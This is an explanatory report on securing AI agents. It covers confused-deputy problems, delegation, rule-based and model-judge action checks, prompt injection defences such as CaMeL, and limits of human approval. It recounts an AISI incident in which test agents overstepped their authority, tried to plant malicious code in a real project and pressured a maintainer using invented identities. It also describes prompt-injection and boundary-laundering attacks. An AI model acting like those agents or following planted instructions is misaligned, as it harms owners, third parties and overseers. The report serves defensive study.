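A program can also do harm by using its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

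The customer had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler contained no error in the usual sense. According to Hardy, the compiler worked with authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and the rules became steadily more complicated.

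Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer hands the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing the file's name. The customer has no ticket for the billing file, so they cannot direct the compiler to it.

The invoice agent also works for two parties. The owner gives it the power to pay, but much of the text that shapes its behaviour comes from whoever sends it email. If it tries to pay a false bill because of a forged message, the bank receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The agent is harder to correct than Hardy's compiler, which did the same thing each time, because a language model may respond differently to a slightly different message.

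Capabilities would help here too. When the owner approves an order, the order system could issue a ticket for one payment, up to the agreed price, to the account already on file. The agent could pay only by presenting that ticket, so an account number in an email would have no effect. The tickets have to be narrow, because one that allowed any use of the bank's payment service would bring back the original problem. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that applies capabilities all the way from the person to the final tool.

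#### When agents pass work to one another

The problem grows when several agents share a job. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, which requires only reading. One email contains text asking for a payment. The first agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the instruction that the job was read-only. The second agent has a valid payment credential and uses it to call the payment service. The service can confirm which agent called, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

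*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as approved. A company could therefore check each agent's permissions separately, find nothing wrong, and still have a pair of agents that can together do what neither should. The paper also warns that agents may keep running after someone stops the agent that supervised them. If the owner cancels a permission halfway through a job, the cancellation has to reach every agent still working under it.

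The usual remedy is to narrow authority at each handover. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that a system violates least privilege from the start if every agent inherits the user's full authority. It adds that no widely deployed system completely solves the problem for agents that delegate to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that an agent can restrict further before passing them on but cannot expand. Cryptography enforces that rule, but in some designs a language model chooses the original scope. If the model grants "make payments" for a job that needs only "read invoices", the cryptography will not correct the mistake.

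### The AI Security Institute incident

An incident in July 2026 showed how far an agent can exceed its authority without leaving its sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models over 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

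AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI had not instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

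These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are poor guides to how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

The sandbox held, and AISI found no attempt to break out of it or attack the institute's own systems. The agents needed only the internet access they already had. In the terms used earlier, they had permission to use the whole internet, but their authority covered only a simulated network and whatever tools they needed for it. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around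 it. Agents have also broken out of isolation in companies' own tests.

People stopped the worst of the harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

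AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It saw only a few events, under unusual conditions and with configurations that the public cannot buy, and it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit their use of the internet. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

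Experts interpreted it differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AISI asked its agents to hack and they did, so talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, gives more weight to the models. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers with strong financial reasons to remove it, which suggests to him that it is hard to remove. Both views are reasons to restrict what an agent can reach, Mitchell's because people choose what access to leave open and Hobbhahn's because training cannot be trusted to stop the agent from using it.

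### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". So an agent should not have any permission that lets it change the controls on it.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the bank accepts payments only to approved suppliers, but copies its list each night from the furniture maker's supplier records. If the invoice agent can edit those records, it can add an account today and pay it tomorrow. The approved list would then offer no protection, even though every part of the system worked as designed. The owner could prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to the records and having the bookkeeper confirm new accounts through a separate login.

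The same rule applies to the software that issues credentials. In Noyan's design, a separate service chooses the agent's permissions, because an agent that an attacker has taken over can't be trusted to limit itself. Surapani and colleagues add that, even without an attacker, training rewards agents for meeting measurable goals, and agents sometimes meet them in ways that defeat their purpose. An agent's own judgment of what it may do is therefore a weak substitute for a check outside the agent.

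A reviewer could check which logins can change each control on the agent. The review should include logins the agent might borrow from another agent, and people it could persuade to make the change, such as the bookkeeper.

### Configuration errors and the cost of fixing them

Many security engineers would describe most of these failures as configuration errors with known remedies. Amazon made this argument after the Financial Times reported that one of the company's AI coding tools had caused an outage in December 2025. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to the company, the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. But The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) reports that the tools had the same permissions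 as human operators, and that Amazon's cloud division made peer review mandatory only after the incidents.

Amazon has an interest in defending its tools, but its explanation may well be correct. A narrower role would probably have prevented the outage. The explanation also fits the AISI incident, because the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. NIST's specialists take the same view of agents' credentials, but note that standards for narrowing authority along a chain of agents are still developing. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance on agents. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the agencies give much the same advice as NIST's specialists and warn that a compromised agent with too much access could approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs.

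Still, these remedies help only if companies apply them correctly. Amazon sells access controls to much of the world and says it set one up wrongly, so a company with a dozen employees can expect to make mistakes too. The remedies also make agents less useful, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

Noyan tested permissions that change with each task, using 600 invented requests at a fictional company. The experiment weighted 15 permissions by risk and measured how much of this weighted exposure each approach removed, compared with granting every permission. Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9 per cent. When a small language model also read each request and predicted which permissions it needed, the reduction rose to 84.4 per cent. But the system withheld at least one required permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a rate of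 10 per cent or more would be too high for practical use. An attacker who can alter a task's description can also obtain broader permissions.

Hempel and colleagues also found that making their monitor strict left the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks when a second language model judged doubtful actions, but only 42.7 per cent when the monitor refused them all. The second model did not measurably increase the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 2.7 per cent, compared with 47.0 per cent for an unprotected agent. On a related test in which the attacker kept rewriting its messages, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. Much of the lost usefulness can therefore be recovered, but only by relying on a model's judgement again.

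Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for extra access. An agent would start with a few permissions and borrow more for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills gradually. The price would rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination, according to the multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things outside. An agent with one of the three would pay 1.5 times the basic price and an agent with two would pay 3 times, while the system would refuse the third outright. Earlier access would continue to count after it expired, because the agent may still have the information in its conversation. The proposal is untested.

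The invoice agent would have trouble with that rule, because it reads strangers' emails, handles suppliers' bank details and sends money. The furniture maker would have to divide the job. For example, the agent could copy the amount and order number from each email into a form, and an ordinary program with no language model could match the form to an approved order and make the payment. This would be much safer and would probably work nearly as well for routine bills. The bookkeeper would have to handle new suppliers, unusual invoices and the occasional $8,000 timber order by hand.

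That is a small drawback for a job with a known list of suppliers and predictable amounts. Users buy a general office assistant to handle requests that nobody anticipated, so it has no such list. Narrow permissions would reduce its value far more, which gives its deployer a stronger reason to leave them broad.

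## Can software check each action before it is carried out?

Software can check every tool call before it runs, then allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Such an action check can be reliable when it depends on facts the software can look up, but it is much less reliable when it depends on what a message means or who really made a request. A permission covers every payment the invoice agent might make, whereas an action check can allow one payment and stop the next. This is especially useful for a general office assistant, whose permissions have to stay broad.

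Developers can write the check as a set of fixed rules, train a classifier on labelled examples, or use a second language model to judge each action.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule names an event, some conditions and a response. For the invoice agent, one rule might read:

```
WHEN the agent proposes a payment:
  find the order in the order system
  IF the order system does not answer           -> refer to the bookkeeper
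  IF there is no such order                     -> block
  IF the goods have not arrived                 -> block
  IF the firm has already paid for this order   -> block
  IF the account differs from the supplier file -> refer to the bookkeeper
  IF the amount exceeds the agreed price        -> refer to the bookkeeper
  OTHERWISE                                     -> allow
```

This rule would stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice, which the bank's list of approved accounts would not do. The rule uses only facts from the firm's own records, so a forged email cannot change the outcome unless the agent can also edit those records. But the rule will sometimes be wrong. If a supplier delivers one order in two loads and bills for each, the rule blocks the second bill, and the owner has to write an exception. It also cannot detect that the timber was the wrong grade.

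*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind. The software checks the rules before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. When a rule applies, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, take a preset action or have the model reconsider. In the paper's example, a transfer to anyone outside the user's family needs the user's confirmation.

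They tested it on three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one rule per category, and report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe cases. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction was meant to be risky.

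In simulations of household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Self-driving software obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them or got stuck. Speed is no obstacle, since evaluating a rule took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks lasted 25 seconds on average.

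These conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and nobody was trying to get round the rules. A further experiment is a better guide to risks that the rule-writer has not seen. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the examples, and those rules caught 87 per cent of the remaining risky code. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. One rule for the robots prevented spills by banning all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. A person writing rules in a hurry could easily make the same mistakes.

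Rules that search for dangerous text also fail when the same command is written in another form. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that first rewrites commands into a plain form and then applies 170 rules. It also checks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to a website, because each step can be harmless on its own. Yang reports that the system gave the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of 300 scenarios. It did so in 96.7 per cent of another 630 after the rules were revised, so the larger set was not a fresh test. Both figures count missed attacks and false alarms together, although their consequences are very different.

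A rule also needs accurate information to work. An agent may propose to shut down a server because it wrongly believes nobody is using it, and a check that relies on the agent's description will approve the shutdown. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) have the model submit a proposal with its reasons, and separate software compares both with the real state of the system. In their prototype for cloud computing, policy rules blocked 93 per cent of unsafe proposals, and a check of whether the proposal matched its stated reasons caught the other 7 per cent. The typical delay was 12.4 milliseconds. He and Yu built both the prototype and the test it was scored on, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other systems. But comparing a proposal with independent records is sound practice, and the payment rule above does the same.

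### Classifiers and model judges

Nobody can write a rule for every suspicious email, so software can use a classifier, a model (usually a small one) that engineers train on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier gives each new case a score, and the software blocks any case that scores above a threshold set by the deployer. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. The classifier can score the action the agent proposes or the text the agent is about to read.

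*AgentSys* (2026) compares several defences against planted attacks in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini model. With a trained detector from the company ProtectAI, 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 40.6 per cent of ordinary tasks. With a much cruder defence, which repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text, 14.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63.2 per cent of tasks. Fewer than half as many attacks succeeded with the detector, but the agent also completed over a third fewer tasks. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing defence, though they had no obvious reason to favour either of these two.

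A second language model can judge each proposed action without special training. The builder gives it the user's request, the action and a policy in ordinary language, such as "block any email that reveals a customer's personal details". The model can apply policies that nobody could write as an exact rule, but it makes mistakes, and it may read some of the same text that misled the agent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 such judges, including some models built as safety filters. Each scored the danger of 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Given one of each, the best judge rated the attacker's goal as more dangerous 86 per cent of the time and the worst 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

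Ray then chose thresholds meant to keep missed attacks below a set target. With a target of 10 per cent, one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of ordinary requests. With a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything, mainly because the test included too few attacks. The method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) from n examples of attacks, and Ray's procedure used half of the 35 at a time. With 17 examples, the lowest rate it can certify is 5.6 per cent. The judges also saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, and that context would have made some of them easier to classify.

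Context helps capable judges. Ray prepared 123 pairs of cases; within each pair, the instruction and action were the same, and the only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from outside text. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the outside version as more suspicious about 97 per cent of the time. A model with 3 billion did so 56 per cent of the time, and one with half a billion did no better than chance. All three are tiny by current standards, so a leading model would probably do well.

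In a live trial of 949 runs under attack, Ray had a judge model check a small agent's calls before they were carried out. A 3-billion-parameter judge cut the attack success rate from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent, but it blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and task completion fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12 per cent of calls and cut the attack success rate to 3.2 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

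Judges seem to work better as a second stage. One did in Hempel and colleagues' monitor, which consulted the judge only about doubtful actions. Yang's system also applies its rules first and consults a judge model about unclear cases. If the model is unavailable, the system refers the action for review. When the rules and the judge disagree, the stricter verdict applies, so an attacker who fools the judge cannot get a flagged action released, but the judge also cannot clear the rules' false alarms.

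### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its check catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
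| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The check misses one harmful action every two days and raises about 100 false alarms a day. Only 9.5 of 109.4 alerts, or about 9 per cent, are real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

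Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. If the check caught 99 per cent of harmful actions, the share would still be 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to nearly half. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, which seems more likely for a firm that nobody is attacking, about 1 per cent of alerts would be real. With Gemma's false-alarm rate of 78 per cent, the company would get about 7,800 false alarms a day.

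The furniture maker's agent might take 200 actions a day, five for each of 40 invoices. At the rates in the table, the bookkeeper would see two false alarms a day and a real alert about every five days, which is manageable. One harmful action would get through about every 100 days. At the company with 10,000 actions a day, someone would need to review more than 100 alerts a day and may stop reading them carefully.

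Adding a second check reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the company adds one with the same error rates, and the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. If the company acts when either check flags an action, it misses one harmful action every 40 days but gets about 200 false alarms a day. If it acts only when both checks flag an action, false alarms fall to about one a day, but it misses about one harmful action a day. Two language models that read the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller in both cases.

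Repeated attempts are a further problem. If a check misses a share β of harmful actions and a hijacked agent makes H harmful attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)^H

provided that the misses are independent. For a check that catches 95 per cent and an agent that tries 20 times, this is 64 per cent. The company should therefore suspend an agent after a few blocked attempts rather than let it keep trying.

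### Which policies a check can enforce

Some policies are beyond any check of this kind, however accurate it is. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before it breaks a rule. The argument rests on three limits:

1. The monitor has to judge each run of the program by itself, because it cannot observe what would have happened in other runs.
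2. It cannot see the future. If a run has broken the policy so far, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right.
3. If it is going to reject a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

The only policies that fit within these limits are safety properties, which require that some particular bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it blocks sending in the second. The furniture maker could use the same rule to stop its agent from sending email after it has opened the payroll.

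A monitor can never establish that an agent has broken a policy that every supplier must eventually be paid, because the agent could still pay tomorrow. A 30-day deadline would let the monitor detect a violation, but blocking the agent's next action on day 30 would not pay the supplier. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory to deal with this kind of difficulty by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of a deadline or a supplier's withdrawal by direct debit.

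Secrecy is also hard to enforce. An email leaks payroll information if it would have been different had the payroll been different, and the monitor cannot determine that from one run. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all email after the agent opens the payroll, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. At the extreme, Schneider notes, a monitor could satisfy any enforceable policy by forbidding everything.

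The theory also implies that monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so a company can add rules one at a time without weakening the existing ones.

#### Four complications for agents

In a July 2026 paper, Ray extends this theory to AI agents, for which four of the theory's usual assumptions are doubtful. Ray proves separate results for the different complications and does not claim a single theorem covering them all.

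A check can look up whether an account is on the approved list, but a person or a program has to judge whether an email contains personal information, and that judgement may be wrong. A check can enforce any safety property whose relevant history it can track, provided the facts are certain. If they are uncertain, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false alarms, and no combination of checks using the same information can do better. Better information can lower both rates, which is a reason to connect the payment check to the order system before paying for a more sophisticated method of judging.

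Suppose the owner wants a confirmation to follow every payment. A system can enforce this if it can hold each payment until the confirmation exists. A check that must allow or block the payment immediately cannot, because it would either release money, perhaps irreversibly, without knowing whether the confirmation will come, or block a payment that was about to meet the policy. The held actions that Hempel and colleagues tested therefore widen the range of policies a company can enforce, as well as providing more time.

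An agent can pay any amount to any number of recipients, so a rule that sets a daily limit for each supplier needs a running total for each one. Ray shows that software can analyse such rules in advance if the totals only ever rise and the rules compare each one with a fixed limit. Spending caps and most quotas meet these conditions. But if a rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, and can test whether they have reached zero, people can write any computer program in it. No tool can then work out in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Companies that want to check their rules for mistakes are therefore better off with a simple language, even if it makes some rules clumsy to write.

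Outsiders write some of the text. A judge's error rate, measured on ordinary examples, may rise when an attacker can influence what the judge reads. In Ray's tests, one fixed change to the text raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. If a company has calibrated its check so that at most a share δ of tasks should go wrong, and an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η at each step, the guarantee over H steps weakens to

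δ + Hη

An increase of just one percentage point per step adds up to 20 points over a task of 20 steps.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. One agent may give up after a refusal, while another tries a different harmful action, and testing the judge on recorded examples does not show which will happen. In 389 paired runs with the stricter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. A fair test therefore has to run the agent and the check together.

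Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can establish that an agent is safe. Software can compare a plan with company policy before the agent starts, but it can confirm that the surroundings are suitable only after observing them, and it can check physical movement only while it is happening. Their argument is strongest for robots, such as their example of one that visits patients' rooms. An office agent moves nothing, so the movement layer is of little use there. But an order can be cancelled after the agent plans a payment and before it makes it, so the payment rule should check the order system just before paying.

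### Prompt injection

Many of the judge's difficulties arise because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and only learned habits determine which parts it follows. A bank's payment form, by contrast, has separate boxes for the amount and the reference, so typing "pay double" in the reference box does not change the amount. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the standard example of a stranger who emails someone's AI assistant and tells it to forward all of that person's mail.

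This has affected major products. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk for applications of this kind.

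Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over outside text, and builders can mark that text as data or filter it before the model reads it. These measures reduce the risk and are often easy to add. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that such prompts and training come with no formal guarantee. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten published defences and found that standard tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstated how well the defences withstood attackers who adapt.

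### Separating instructions from data

The other approach is to assume that outside text will fool the model that reads it, and to build the agent to limit the damage. The best-known design is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind published in March 2025. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), a post on a security blog, calls it an important advance because it treats language models as untrusted parts of a secure system. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years, was also impressed. CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use two models, and on ideas about tracking information that security researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

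If the furniture maker's owner asked a CaMeL agent to pay this week's bills, it would work roughly like this:

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program: fetch the invoices, extract the order number and amount from each, look up the supplier's account, and pay.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs something from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which can read the email but has no tools. That model returns only the order number and the amount.
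3. The software labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels. For example, it could reject any payment to an account number that came from an email.

A request for the customer list in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. The email can still lead the quarantined model to report the wrong amount, so the separation alone does not prevent an overpayment. The owner would need a policy at step 4, or the payment rule described earlier, to compare the amount with the order.

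#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but measurements differ on how much work the agent can still do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports comparable performance on tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own design completed 59 and let few attacks through. *AgentSys* also reports that CaMeL completed about 30 per cent of tasks, less than half of what an undefended agent completes.

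Differences in models and set-ups probably explain part of the disagreement. The privileged model has to write a program that handles the tools' results before it has seen any. A weak model does this badly, and even a strong one struggles without a description of the form the results will take. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues had to add such descriptions to get reasonable performance in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), which tested groups of agents sharing professional tasks such as looking up equipment records. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The drop therefore seems to shrink as models improve, though it remains considerable.

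They also measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, with 949 attempts for each model and design. The last column shows their own improved version.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
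| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's low rate is probably a sign of weakness, since the model completed only 28 per cent of ordinary tasks and may have been no better at carrying out an attacker's. But if GPT-5.5, one of the newest models, resists every attack without help, a company may not want to lose a tenth or more of the agent's work by adding CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the attacks in this test are fixed, and that large trials with adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model. Anthropic's figures for repeated attacks on Opus 4.7 also suggest that training has not solved the problem. A strong model alone may be good enough for an agent that drafts replies, but CaMeL's separation is easier to justify for one that can empty a bank account.

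#### Where the separation breaks down

The table also shows a few attacks succeeding when each agent runs CaMeL separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced all of them to the same cause, which they call boundary laundering. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database and coordinating agents correctly treated this instruction as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the details to the outsider as well.

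This is a version of the confused deputy problem, and it can arise even if no single agent is faulty. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of agents arranged in this way can always lose control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted text and the agents are flexible enough to pass on what their tools return. They propose giving each request separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps anything from a tool's results out of the instruction channel. In their tests of professional tasks, this lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

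A narrower limit on CaMeL's policies follows from Schneider's result. The policies run when the agent is about to use a tool, so they cannot express a requirement such as "resolve the security alert or pass it to a person before you finish". But a CaMeL agent writes its whole plan before it acts, so software can examine all the ways the plan might unfold. Schneider explicitly excluded this kind of analysis from the theory of monitors because it uses more information than a monitor has.

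Nikolaou and colleagues take advantage of this. Their system converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and tests it with a model checker, a program that searches every path for a violation. If the checker finds one, the system sends that path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. For the invoice agent, the system could reject a plan in which any path leads to a payment without a confirmation afterwards, before the agent has paid anyone. However, the diagram simplifies loops, so the system may reject some safe plans. Even if a plan includes a confirmation, it may not be sent if the email server is down.

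Planning in advance suits jobs with predictable steps. It works less well when an agent must read a document to find out what to do next, because the document would have to shape the plan. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The designs in that paper all make agents safer by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

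Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models working without the separation.

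An attacker could not add steps to these plans, but a misleading page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Policies help little here, because a request to click at a certain point on the screen doesn't show what the click will do. If the agent instead requests a payment of $1,240 to a named account, software can compare the request with the order. The furniture maker would therefore do better to connect its agent to the bank's payment service than to let it click through the bank's website.

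## Does human oversight work in practice?

Human oversight works when a person has few decisions to make, can check the facts without relying on the agent, and has the authority to reject an action. It works badly as the main control on an agent that takes hundreds of mostly harmless actions a day. The same limits apply to action checks that refer decisions to a person, since a check that sends a doubtful payment to the bookkeeper is only as reliable as the bookkeeper's answer.

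### Approving, watching and stopping

The word "oversight" covers three jobs with different requirements.

When an agent needs a person's approval before acting, it waits for the decision, so the person has as much time as the business can spare. A bookkeeper approving a payment, for example, needs to see the payment itself, with the account number and the matching order, because the agent's summary may repeat whatever misled the agent. The system must also block the payment if the bookkeeper refuses or does not answer.

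A person monitoring an agent in real time has to intervene between the first sign of trouble and the harm, because the agent does not wait for them. They might have ten minutes if the agent is rewriting a program and two seconds if it is making a payment. They need a live record of the agent's actions and a way to interrupt it.

Stopping an agent requires less knowledge of each action than approving actions individually, but more authority. Someone has to know which agents are running, be able to halt them, and be authorised to do so before anyone is sure that something is wrong. In a large organisation, an employee may notice a problem but be unable to stop the agent, and the manager who could stop it may not have been told.

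### What users do with approval prompts

The best recent evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

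A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 per cent of proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they read plans more carefully. However, people also have opinions about plans that they don't have about routine commands.

To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

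| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second layer to auto mode. They caught about 5 per cent of the commands it missed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. The share of dangerous commands they refused also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

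Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it can run for longer without interruption. The testers were working on an invented project, so a destructive command would not have harmed them, and boredom may have made the decline steeper. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for a careful professional, though it is still good evidence that a prompt alone does not make people read.

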